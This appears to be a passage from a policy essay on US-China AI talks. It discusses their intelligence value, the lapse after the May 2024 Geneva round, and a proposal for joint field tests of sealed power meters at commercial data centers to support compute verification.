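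Governments can also use talks to gather intelligence. Former American officials say the renewed dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read these statements too, which gives them a reason to say little. Dialogue can also stop. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and left office without holding a second.

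Technical work may last longer than summit promises because it gives both sides results they can use. Engineers from the two countries could test a sealed power meter at a commercial data center, whose owner has trade secrets to protect but no intelligence intercepts. They could run known training and inference workloads, add the power smoothing that grid operators increasingly require, and publish how often the meter was wrong. Both governments would then have real measurements from a whole site, which research on these meters still lacks. Each would also learn what the other's security officers object to before anyone proposed installing a meter on a classified network.
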